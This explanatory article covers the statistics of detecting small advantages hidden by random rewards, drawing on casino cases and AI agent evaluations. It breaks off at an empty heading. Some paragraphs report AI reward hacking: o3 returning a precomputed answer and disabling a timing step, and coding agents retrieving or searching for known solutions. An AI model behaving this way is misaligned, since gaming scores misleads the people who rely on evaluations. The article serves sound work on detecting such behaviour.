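# Detecting Small Systematic Advantages Hidden by Random Rewards

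## What does it mean for an advantage to be hidden by noise?

Many activities give rewards that depend partly on chance. A gambler wins or loses each bet, a fund gains or loses each day, and an AI agent passes or fails each test task. An evaluator, such as a casino's security office, an investor or an AI developer, judges the agent, which is the person, firm or program making the choices. The evaluator sees the results and wants to know whether the agent has an advantage. An agent with an advantage would keep scoring above the ordinary level if play went on indefinitely. A large advantage is soon visible in the results, but a small one can be hidden by the random variation between trials. For thousands of trials, the record can look much as it would without the advantage.

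### A small edge on an even-money bet

Suppose an agent stakes one unit on each coin flip and either wins or loses one unit. If the coin is fair, its average reward is zero. This is the *baseline*, the average reward expected from an agent with neither an exploit nor unusual skill. An agent that wins 50.5% of its bets has an average reward of 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01 units per bet. An agent's *edge*, written Δ, is the amount by which its true average reward exceeds the baseline, so here Δ = 0.01. Edges of this size occur in practice. *Casino Math* (Hannum and Cabot, 2005), a handbook for casino managers, puts a skilled blackjack card counter's advantage over the house at 0.5% to 1.5%.

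The *noise*, σ, is the standard deviation of the reward across trials, roughly the typical distance between a single result and the average. Every result of the coin bet is +1 or −1 and the average is close to zero, so σ is almost exactly 1. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the edge divided by the noise, d = Δ/σ = 0.01, so a single bet changes the agent's balance by a hundred times its edge.

Repetition makes the edge easier to detect because the expected gain grows faster than the random swings. After n bets, the expected gain is nΔ, but the standard deviation of the total is only σ√n because independent wins and losses partly cancel. After 1,000 bets, the expected gain is 10 units and the standard deviation is about 32. An agent with the edge still finishes behind more than a third of the time, and an agent without it finishes 10 or more units ahead nearly four times in ten. A total of exactly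 +10 is weak evidence of an edge, since that result is only about 5% more probable with the edge than without it.

The same comparison can be made using the average reward per bet, whose standard deviation is the *standard error*, σ/√n. The standard error is 0.032 after 1,000 bets, about three times the edge, and 0.001 after a million bets, a tenth of the edge. Detecting this edge reliably takes tens of thousands of bets.

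Luck can hide even much larger edges. Hannum and Cabot consider 1,000 one-unit bets on red at American roulette, where the house edge is 5.26%. The casino expects to win 52.6 units, with a standard deviation of 31.6, so a player has about a 4.5% chance of finishing ahead.

### The test and its two errors

To decide whether an agent has an edge, the evaluator states two hypotheses. The *null hypothesis* is that the agent has no edge (Δ = 0), and the *alternative hypothesis* is that it has an edge of a stated size, here Δ = 0.01. The evaluator picks a threshold for the total in advance and flags any agent that finishes above it.

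The *false alarm rate*, α, is the probability that the test flags an agent with no edge. Many researchers set it at 5%, which after 1,000 coin bets puts the threshold at a net gain of about 52 units. *Power* is the probability that the test flags an agent that does have the stated edge. That agent's expected gain is only 10 units, so it must beat its expectation by about 42 units to be flagged, which happens about 9% of the time. The test misses the other 91% of such agents, so not being flagged is only weak evidence that an agent has no edge. Lowering the threshold to zero raises the power to about 61%, but the test then also flags about 49% of agents with no edge. The probability that a flagged agent has no edge is different from α, because it also depends on how common real edges are.

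People can exploit a test's low power. Hannum and Cabot describe a slot-machine operator who compared each machine's takings with its statistical limits once a month. Dishonest employees worked out how much they could steal without pushing a machine outside its limits, so random variation hid the thefts. Quarterly or annual checks would have exposed them, because the limits, as a percentage of the money played, narrow as more bets accumulate.

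### Luck, real skill or an exploit

An agent that finishes above the line may have been lucky. It may instead have *real skill*, an edge that comes from doing the intended task better, or an *exploit*, an edge that comes from a flaw in the game, the environment or the scoring. Running more trials will eventually show whether there is an edge and will measure its size, Δ, more precisely. But more trials will not show where the edge comes from, because an edge of 0.01 from skill and an edge of 0.01 from marked cards can produce exactly the same spread of totals.

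A London casino faced a hidden advantage of this kind in August 2012, when the professional gambler Phil Ivey won just over £7.7 million at punto banco, a form of baccarat that is normally a game of pure chance. The house edge in this game is 1.06% or 1.24%, depending on the bet, according to the High Court judgment, *Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Limited* (Mitting, 2014). Ivey and a companion used cards whose back pattern was very slightly off-centre. Feigning superstition, they persuaded the croupier to turn the high-value cards round, so that they could then recognise those cards before betting. Perfect use of this trick gives the player an edge of about 6.5%.

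The size of the win alone would not have proved that they had an advantage. They played roughly ten shoes with the sorted cards, at perhaps eighty hands a shoe and with stakes rising to £150,000, which implies a standard deviation of £3 million to £4 million. The win was therefore between two and three standard deviations above what the house edge predicted, which is suspicious but possible for a very lucky high roller. The casino investigated because it investigated every large win. Nobody there had heard of the technique before. The head of security first checked for collusion by staff and for a camera in the shuffling machine, and found neither. Then a colleague laid three of the cards on plain paper, noticed that their long edges differed, and went back to the video.

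By the time of the trial, the two sides agreed on the method and on the 6.5%, but disputed whether it counted as cheating. Ivey considered it a legal way to beat the house. The UK Supreme Court, in *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd* (2017), held that he had taken positive steps to fix the deck in a game whose essence is chance. The ruling depended on what the game was supposed to be, which no number of results could have established. Hannum and Cabot's advice to managers also uses statistics to detect an anomaly but not to explain it. When a game's takings fall outside the limits, they tell the manager to ask whether the data are correct, something extraordinary happened, a machine or an employee made an error, players are cheating or staff are stealing.

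An AI system is *reward hacking* when it follows a strategy that scores highly without achieving what its designers wanted the score to measure. The system need not intend to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's code instead found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed. The code also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR notes that even on automatically scored tasks, telling a clever optimisation from a hack often takes specialist knowledge.

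Small flaws in a reward can go unnoticed for months. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a reward signal that the company had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal also tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. A single mention looked harmless, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 before OpenAI measured it. The company found the first link to the cause only with GPT-5.4. Training combines the scores of very many answers, so it can respond to a slight preference that a person reading answers one at a time would attribute to style.

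### Where the baseline comes from

An edge is measured from a baseline, and casinos are unusual because anyone can compute the baseline from the rules. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so a one-unit bet on red has an average reward of 18/38 − 20/38 = −0.0526. A player who breaks even in the long run therefore has an edge of about 0.05. Slot machines have a similarly fixed margin in their software. In June 2014, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Russians engineer a brilliant slot machine cheat* (2017), accountants in St. Louis saw that several machines had paid out far more than they took in over two days, without any major jackpot. Two days of results were enough to suggest cheating because the accountants knew what the machines should have earned and the lack of jackpots ruled out the most obvious form of luck.

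For most other agents, the evaluator has to estimate the baseline, and an error in that estimate does more harm than noise because extra trials don't shrink it. In the coin bet, if the evaluator assumes a baseline of zero but the game pays every player 0.01 per bet, an ordinary agent will be about 10,000 units ahead after a million bets, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Luck can't explain that total, so the test will almost certainly flag the agent even though it has no edge.

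In trading, a rising market can have the same effect as that generous game. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six language models trade 56 large American stocks in replays of 2020, 2022 and 2026. One run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% in the 2020 replay. It beat a fund tracking the S&P 500 by 8 percentage points, but trailed an equal holding of all 56 stocks by 15 points and a mechanical trend-following rule by 42. The model may also have drawn on information about 2020 from its training data. Across 91 runs, Wang found no statistically significant *alpha*, the part of a return that remains after subtracting what the market and common investment styles returned. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year, too large to detect a skill worth 3 points. The average over all the runs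 is more informative, at −2.3% a year with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to have an advantage. *StockBench* (2025), an earlier test over four months, reported that most models beat a buy-and-hold strategy, which had returned only 0.4%. In Wang's replay of the falling market of 2022, all six models also lost less than the index on average, because they kept much of their money in cash. Beating buy-and-hold in a flat or falling market may therefore show only caution. Timing errors can also create a false advantage. A simple rule for trading on headlines earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched news to prices by calendar date, which let the rule act on evening news at that afternoon's price. The rule lost 0.07% when it received each headline only at publication and traded at the next opening price.

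Forecasting agents can be compared with the price on a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price serves as the crowd's probability. On live evidence, no model beat the market in *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark that uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Google's Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080 when it worked from search results that two services had filtered by date, far better than the market had done on live evidence. The filters had let later information through. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler leak. A model that knows it is answering in 2025 can work out that Queen Elizabeth did not live to 100, because the question already has an answer and she would have turned 100 in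 2026. They add that a comparison with human forecasters may be circular, since the model may have read the humans' forecasts and copied them.

Coding agents have no market price, so developers tend to compare a new model's pass rate with those of older models. That works only if the older models solved the tasks themselves. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites an audit by the software company Cursor in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard set of programming tasks. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. When Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, closed the leaks that exposed answers, nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. Two models with the same pass rate can therefore differ a good deal in skill.

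One way around this is to plant the flaws and log every use of them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this for a collection of text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, so they could report how often each model won without hacking. That win rate is still an imperfect baseline, because most of the models hacked more as the games got harder. The games they played without hacking were therefore probably the easier ones, and the rate probably overstates what they can do.

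## How many trials does it take to see a small edge?

Before running a test, an evaluator who has chosen a baseline can calculate how many trials the test needs. The number depends on the edge Δ, the noise σ, the false alarm rate α and the power. The basic calculation assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of trials n in advance, that the trials are independent, and that the total reward is roughly normal, as the total of many independent rewards usually is.

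### The fixed-sample formula

After n trials, the total reward relative to the baseline averages nΔ with the edge and zero without it. Its standard deviation is σ√n in both cases.

The false alarm rate α determines the threshold. A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so for α = 5% the evaluator puts the threshold at 1.645σ√n. In general, the threshold is z_α σ√n, where z_α is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability α.

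The power then sets n. A normal variable lands above a point 0.842 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. To catch 80% of the agents with the edge, the evaluator needs their expected total, nΔ, to lie 0.842σ√n above the threshold. Writing z_power for 0.842, this gives

nΔ = z_α σ√n + z_power σ√n.

Dividing both sides by Δ√n and squaring gives the sample size:

n = (z_α + z_power)² σ²/Δ² = (z_α + z_power)²/d².

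For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, (1.645 + 0.842)² is about 6.18, so n = 6.18/d². Detecting the edge in the coin bet, where d = 0.01, therefore takes about 61,800 bets. By then the agent with the edge is 618 units ahead on average, with a standard deviation of 249, and the threshold for detecting an edge is 409.

| Signal-to-noise ratio d | Trials at α = 5%, power 80% (6.18/d²) | Trials at α = 0.1%, power 90% (19.1/d²) |
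|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 618 | 1,910 |
| 0.01 | 61,800 | 191,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.18 million | 19.1 million |

Detecting an edge one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many trials. Stricter error rates increase the number much less. The last column has one-fiftieth of the false alarms and half the misses, and needs about three times as many trials. Textbook examples can mislead readers about how many trials a small edge requires. *Power*, a statistics tutorial, tests for an average of 105 against 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so d = 0.5, and its sample of 25 cases is enough for 80% power.

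The evaluator has to choose Δ before seeing the results, and if Δ is too large, the test can easily miss the true edge. If the true edge in the coin bet is 0.005, a test designed for 0.01 detects it only 34% of the time. A sensible choice is the smallest edge that would matter. When the number of trials is already fixed, the evaluator can instead solve the formula for Δ to find the smallest edge that the test would reliably detect, (z_α + z_power)σ/√n.

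The formula also assumes that the baseline is known. If the evaluator has to estimate it by running a second, equally noisy agent, the difference between the two averages has variance σ²/n + σ²/n, twice the variance with a known baseline. Each agent then needs twice as many trials, 12.4/d², and the whole experiment needs four times as many. For d = 0.01, that is about 124,000 trials per agent.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts the formula to two language models that answer the same questions. In the worked example, the goal is an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in average score. Because the test is two-sided, meaning that it flags a difference in either direction, z_α rises from 1.645 to 1.96. With a variance of 1/9 for the difference in scores on a question, the formula gives 969 questions. Miller derives the 1/9 from evenly spread scores with a correlation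 of 0.5 between the models, but those assumptions give a variance of 1/12, which reduces the number to about 730. Both figures support Miller's advice that a new test should have on the order of a thousand questions.

Pass-or-fail scoring is noisier than that. Near a 50% pass rate, each model's score on a question has a variance of 0.25, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 7,700 questions per model if the models' successes are independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, similarly warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. It reanalysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Those models may still differ in ability, since a test that small would miss many real gaps.

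### Why a cleverer test of the same results does not help

An evaluator might hope to save trials by replacing the total with a better statistic. For normally distributed rewards there isn't one. The natural measure of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the results are with the edge than without it. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of 1933, no test with the same false alarm rate has more power than one that flags agents whose likelihood ratio is high enough. For a single reward x, measured from the baseline, the logarithm of the ratio is

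(Δ/σ²)(x − Δ/2).

Adding this up over n trials gives (Δ/σ²)(total − nΔ/2). This sum depends on the individual rewards only through their total, so the threshold on the total is the best possible test.

Each trial adds little evidence. When the agent has the edge, x averages Δ, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio averages Δ²/2σ², or d²/2, per trial. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two normal distributions, a standard measure of how easy they are to distinguish from data. For the coin bet it is 0.00005, so after 20,000 bets the total averages 1, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 2.7.

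Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, derives a limit that applies to every possible test. Some records of n trials could come from either kind of agent, and whatever verdict a test gives on such a record is wrong for one of them. The overlap between the two distributions of records therefore puts a floor under the error rates. Two standard inequalities (Cauchy–Schwarz and Jensen) express that floor through the divergence, which simply adds up over independent trials. The larger of the two error rates is at least

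¼ e^(−nd²/2).

A test with both error rates at or below δ therefore needs at least 2 ln(1/8δ)/d² trials. For δ = 5% this is 1.83/d², or about 18,300 coin bets. The threshold on the total needs 10.8/d² trials for the same error rates, so Rogers's bound is loose by a factor of about six. But the bound also grows as 1/d², so no test can improve on that scaling. Stopping early when the evidence is strong can reduce the average number of trials by a constant factor. Lowering σ helps more because it raises d.

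### N0, the gamblers' measure

Gamblers who play with an edge have their own version of this calculation. They call it N0, the number of trials at which the expected gain equals one standard deviation of the total. *Long Term Index*, a page on a website for video poker players, derives it by setting nΔ equal to σ√n, which gives

N0 = σ²/Δ² = 1/d².

After N0 trials, the player has about an 84% chance of being ahead. For the coin bet, N0 is 10,000.

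The fixed-sample formula then gives 6.18 N0 trials for the looser error rates in the table and 19.1 N0 for the stricter ones. The evaluator needs more trials than the gambler because the gambler has already computed the edge from the payouts and only wants to come out ahead. An evaluator who stopped at N0 trials with a 5% false alarm rate would detect only 26% of the agents with the edge.

Video poker is a useful example because the machine deals from a fresh deck and displays its payouts, so anyone with a computer can calculate the return from perfect play. *Values of "NO" for Various Games and Levels of Cashback* (Dunbar, 2006) lists the variance and N0 for many versions of the game and is the source of the first four columns below. The last column multiplies N0 by 6.18.

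| Game | Return (rounded) | Variance per hand | N0 (hands) | Hands at α = 5%, power 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose Deuces | 100.97% | 70.3 | 748,000 | 4.6 million |
| Deuces Wild | 100.76% | 25.8 | 446,000 | 2.8 million |
| Double Bonus | 100.17% | 28.3 | 9.5 million | 59 million |
| 10/6 Double Double Bonus | 100.07% | 42.2 | 94 million | 580 million |

Loose Deuces has the largest edge, but that edge takes more hands to see than the one in Deuces Wild because the variance is almost three times as high. At 500 hands an hour and 40 hours a week, a player plays about a million hands a year, so N0 for 10/6 Double Double Bonus is more than ninety years of full-time play. A casino rebate of 0.5% of the money played would cut N0 to 1.3 million hands, because the rebate multiplies the edge by about eight and a half, which divides N0 by about seventy.

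Blackjack gives smaller numbers. *Risk and Reward*, Werthamer's book on the mathematics of the game, compares a card counter with a recreational player over sessions of 1,000 rounds. The counter gains 10 units on average but still loses 44% of the sessions, while the recreational player loses 5 units on average but wins 46% of them. These figures imply an N0 of very roughly 44,000 rounds for the counter. The casino's task is somewhat easier because it compares the counter's results with an ordinary customer's average loss, not with zero, so the edge it is looking for is 15 units per session. Even so, it would need about 80,000 rounds for a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. At a round a minute, that is over 1,300 hours of play by one customer, which is one reason casinos watch how people bet instead of waiting for their winnings to add up.

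### Edges with the same average but a different shape

So far the edge has been a slight shift in the odds on every trial. Now suppose a second agent wins exactly half of its coin bets, but a bug in the payout software gives it an extra 10 units on one bet in a thousand. Its edge is also 0.01 per bet, and the two agents are nearly indistinguishable by their totals. The occasional bonus raises the variance from 1 to about 1.1, so a test on the total takes about 64,000 bets instead of 62,000.

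Looking at individual payouts is far quicker. A fair game never pays 10 units on a one-unit bet, so a single bonus proves the game is not fair. The chance of seeing at least one bonus in n bets is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 80% after about 1,600 bets. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives the general principle that the number of trials depends on how far apart the two whole distributions are, which can be far even when their means are similar. In one of its examples, an event has probability ε under one hypothesis and cannot happen under the other. Telling the two apart then takes on the order of 1/ε trials, not 1/ε². This is consistent with Rogers's bound, since the divergence of the buggy game from the fair one is about 0.001 per bet, twenty times the figure for the agent that wins 50.5% of the time.

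This advantage disappears if the bonus is rare enough. A bonus of 1,000 units on one bet in 100,000 also averages 0.01, but an 80% chance of seeing it even once takes about 161,000 bets, more than detecting the steady edge takes. In this game, watching for the bonus is quicker than detecting a steady edge of the same average only if the bonus is below about 380 units.

Inspecting individual results also helps less when honest play produces jackpots. Suppose someone doubles the frequency of natural royal flushes, which pay 800 to 1 in Deuces Wild. A single one doesn't prove cheating, because honest machines deal them too. At the looser error rates, detecting the cheating would take roughly 400,000 hands by counting natural royal flushes, compared with roughly 600,000 by tracking total winnings. Inspecting individual results therefore helps an evaluator most when the exploit produces something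 that ordinary play cannot.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Reward distributions have *heavy tails* when very rare, very large results supply much of the average or the variance. Deuces Wild video poker is a mild case. Jensen's *Optimal Drawing Strategy for Deuces Wild Video Poker* computed the exact probability of every paying hand under perfect play. The natural royal flush comes up about once in 45,000 hands. Jensen's probabilities imply that it supplies 1.8 percentage points of the 100.76% return and 55% of the variance. Without it, the return would be 99.0% and the player would have no edge.

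After 45,000 hands, about 37% of perfect players have yet to see a natural royal. On average these players have lost 1% of what they bet, so to them the game looks like a losing one. The missing jackpot also makes their estimate of the return look more precise than it is. They would estimate σ at about 3.4, when it is really 5.1, and so put the standard error of their average return at 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.4.

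A jackpot that does arrive can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a malfunction pays out 1,000 units once during 10,000 fair coin bets. The payout raises the average reward to about 0.1, but it also raises the sample standard deviation from 1 to about 10, so the standard error is also about 0.1. The average is then only one standard error above zero, which a routine significance test would not flag. An evaluator who instead used the fair game's standard deviation, which the rules fix at 1, would find the total ten standard deviations above expectation.

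Larger samples normally fix both problems, because the number of jackpots varies less relative to its average. By N0, a Deuces Wild player has seen about ten natural royals on average, and the normal approximation works fairly well. This requires the variance to be finite, as Miller notes when recommending standard errors for model tests. Scores from 0 to 1 always have finite variance. Trading profits and program speed-ups have no upper limit, and METR's example of code that appeared to run almost infinitely fast shows how extreme one result can be. If the chance of a reward above x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5, the average is finite but the variance is not. The typical error of the sample mean then shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as many trials instead of four. The formula for n no longer applies, because it requires a finite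 σ.

### The rule of three

Often a rare event, such as an exploit, never appears even in thousands of trials, and the evaluator wants to know how common it could still be. If an event has probability p on each trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without the event, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, which is one in a thousand for 3,000 trials.

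A video poker player can use the rule to decide when a missing jackpot is suspicious. If a fair machine produces a natural royal flush once every 45,000 hands on average, the player would have to go about 136,000 hands without one before the machine's fairness became implausible at the 5% level.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that a drug trial did not find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, but only after checking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Exploits need the same check, because an evaluator will count zero cases of an exploit that their checks cannot recognise, however common it is. The 3/n figure is also an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators nevertheless tell companies to use it as the frequency of side effects that came to light only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the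 scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If the trials had only 300 patients, for instance, the rule gives 1% even for a reaction that affects one patient in a million.

The rule bounds how often an exploit occurs. To bound the edge, the evaluator also needs to know g, the most that one use of the exploit can gain. After n clean trials, the edge is below 3g/n. Showing that the edge is less than 0.01 therefore takes 3,000 clean trials if g is 10 and 300,000 if g is 1,000. If the reward has no upper limit, no number of clean trials is enough.

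## Where does the noise in agent evaluations come from?

The sample-size formula assumes that trials are independent and share one noise level, σ. This is true of coin bets but often not of tests of AI agents. Thousands of results may come from only three training runs or a few hundred passages of text, and one grader may have marked them all with the same bias. Results that share a source also share its random error, so they provide less information than the same number of independent results would.

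### Five layers of randomness

An *episode* is one complete attempt by an agent, such as a game or a programming task. Its score depends on at least five things that could have turned out differently.

| Layer | What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The agent's random starting weights and the order of its training data | More training runs |
| Environment | The cards, maps or starting positions, or the timing of a tool's reply | More episodes |
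| The agent's own sampling | The actions or words the agent picks at random | More attempts at each task |
| Choice of tasks | Which problems the evaluator happened to include | More tasks |
| Grader | Mistakes in marking | Repeated grading for random mistakes, comparison with trusted marks for consistent ones |

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured several of these layers separately for two kinds of small agent, one with a memory and one without. Each agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a small map. Reveron-Fonseca trained both kinds from the same 30 random seeds, then ran every trained agent three more times on the same 64 maps. With M maps and R attempts per map, the score of one training run has variance

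σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map/M + σ²_noise/(M·R).

The first term is the real difference in quality between training runs. The second arises because some maps suit one trained agent better than another, and the third is luck in individual attempts. Repeating the attempts shrinks only the third term.

The balance between these terms depends on what the evaluator reports. With the final success rate, about ten training runs of each kind, paired by seed, would detect a 10-point gap with 80% power. Researchers also often report a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent learned the task. Luck in the evaluation accounted for 76% of the variance in that verdict, and detecting the same gap with it would take about a hundred training runs. An agent passed if it reached a threshold of at least 75% on two successive checks, each with one attempt at each of 32 maps, so agents near the threshold passed or failed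 largely by chance.

### More episodes or more training runs?

Suppose an evaluator trains S agents by the same method and tests each one on E new episodes. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of the agents' true average scores, and σ_episode the standard deviation between episodes of a single agent. The overall average then has variance

σ²_run/S + σ²_episode/(S·E).

Take a method whose agents pass about half their episodes, so that σ_episode is 50 percentage points, and suppose σ_run is 4 points.

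| Training runs (S) | Episodes per run (E) | Total episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.2 |

With three training runs, the standard error cannot fall below 4/√3, or 2.3 points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 episodes per run barely reduces the error, while spreading the same 3,000 episodes over thirty runs halves it. The two terms are equal at σ²_episode/σ²_run episodes per run, which is about 156 here. If one training run takes as much compute as c episodes, the best use of a fixed amount of compute is (σ_episode/σ_run)√c episodes per run, or 1,250 when c = 10,000.

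An evaluator who treats the 3,000 episodes from three runs as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 2.5. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate will then flag about 27% of methods that have no advantage.

For a single agent that is already in use, σ_run drops out, because the evaluator doesn't care how other training runs would have turned out. Detecting a 2-point edge over a known baseline, at a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, takes about 3,900 episodes and no retraining. Showing that the training method has a 2-point edge takes at least 25 training runs, even with unlimited episodes. Results for one agent are weak evidence about the method, and results for the method are weak evidence about any one agent. For example, if one training run in ten learns to use a flaw in the scoring, finding no problem in the other nine agents doesn't show that the tenth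 is sound.

### How reinforcement-learning research learned this

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that results in the field could change with the random seed and details of the code. Colas et al. (2018) calculated how many training runs a comparison needs, using the same kind of power calculation that gives the number of coin bets.

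The computation required gave researchers a strong reason to keep using few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time, and that three to ten runs remained the norm. To find out how using so few runs affected published results, Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent only two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100, treating each set as a separate published study.

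Papers on this benchmark usually reported the median score across games, which varied widely from one small set of runs to the next. Some published figures were far above or below what the same algorithm scored on average, and one algorithm that had looked worse than another was probably better. Estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough. Even with 100 runs on each side, Agarwal and colleagues found that two medians for the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

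The median score across games is also biased when runs are few, because noise in the game averages shifts the expected median away from the true median. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1, increasing the number of runs from 5 to 100 shifted the expected median of the algorithm SPR by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a competitor.

One remedy is the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of the 260 scores. It varies less than the median and needs far fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

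The second is a *stratified bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data. For each game, a program randomly draws as many of that game's runs as the original study had, allowing repeats. It then recalculates the overall score, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. On Atari 100k, this worked well with about ten or more runs per game, but with three the ranges were too narrow.

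The interquartile mean can hide exploits because it discards the top and bottom quarters of scores. A rare bug that gives a huge bonus can create an advantage while affecting only scores in the top quarter, so an evaluator who uses the interquartile mean to compare methods should still inspect those scores.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, doubt that better statistics can make small studies reliable. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen simple environments and treated the results as the true performance. They then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes and counted how often the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value. When every environment had equal weight, the intervals missed too often until a study had about 100 training runs per algorithm and environment. Even then,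 the intervals were 0.15 wide on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Many highly cited papers had used one, three or five runs.

This is far more than the ten runs that sufficed on Atari 100k. The difference is probably due in part to Jordan and colleagues requiring the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once and scoring each algorithm relative to the others, whose performance was also uncertain. They conclude that reliable benchmarking often requires too many runs to be practical and should not be the only evidence for a new algorithm. They also want controlled experiments that explain why an algorithm works, which a ranking can't do with any number of runs.

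In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, an agent with memory beat one without by 25 points. More training runs would only have confirmed this gap, but another comparison helped explain it. A memory-free agent of the same size came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory when given the current time step. Rewards in the game shrink with time, and episodes stop after 32 steps, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time step.

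Patterson and colleagues (2024) gave broader guidance on designing such experiments. They share with Jordan and colleagues the practice of testing only fully specified algorithms, which leave no settings for the user to choose. Otherwise a researcher can tune a favoured method more carefully than its rivals, so the comparison partly measures the tuning.

### Rewards that depend on each other within an episode

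An episode may contain hundreds of rewards, one for each time step. These rewards are rarely independent with equal noise. If they were, no test would beat the obvious one, a threshold on their total. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The noise changed over the course of an episode, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated.

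They wanted to detect when a trained agent starts to perform worse. Their test begins with reference episodes from normal operation, from which it estimates the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each time step's reward varies and how closely it moves with every other. If deterioration lowers every reward by the same amount and the rewards are jointly normal, the likelihood ratio depends only on a weighted sum of the rewards. The weights are

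w = Σ⁻¹**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. For uncorrelated rewards, the weight of each step is 1 divided by its variance, so the quietest steps count most. When rewards are correlated, the weights also allow for the information that steps share. The test raises an alarm if the weighted sum falls below a threshold. An evaluator looking for an edge could use the same weights and put the threshold on the other side.

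Over many episodes of T steps each, the gain over the plain total is

G² = (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ**1**)/T².

G² is the factor by which the weighting reduces the number of episodes needed. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Then G² = 1.01 × 101/4, or about 25, so the weighted test needs one twenty-fifth as many episodes as the plain total. The plain total needs more because the noise in the second reward obscures the first. If all steps are equally noisy and uncorrelated, G² is 1 and the weighting doesn't reduce the number of episodes.

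In the Pendulum simulation, where the agent balances a pole, the variance of some steps was up to 100,000 times that of others. Greenberg and Mannor raised the penalty for using force, which lowers rewards throughout an episode. The weighted tests detected the change in every trial, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain mean did not detect it even when the penalty was three times its normal size. Both kinds of test had a false alarm rate of about 5% per 30 episodes. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the plain-mean test did better with the first 100 time steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps, because the later steps added more noise than information.

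The weighted test can fail when the change is not uniform. With a longer pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the test performed worse. With a shorter pole, it raised an alarm even though the total reward had risen. An alarm may therefore mean that the pattern of rewards has changed without any drop in the average. The most robust version ran the plain mean alongside two tests that use the covariances, with slightly less power. Every version that uses Σ needs a good estimate of it, and 300 reference episodes gave reasonable results for HalfCheetah.

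### Repeated runs of language-model agents

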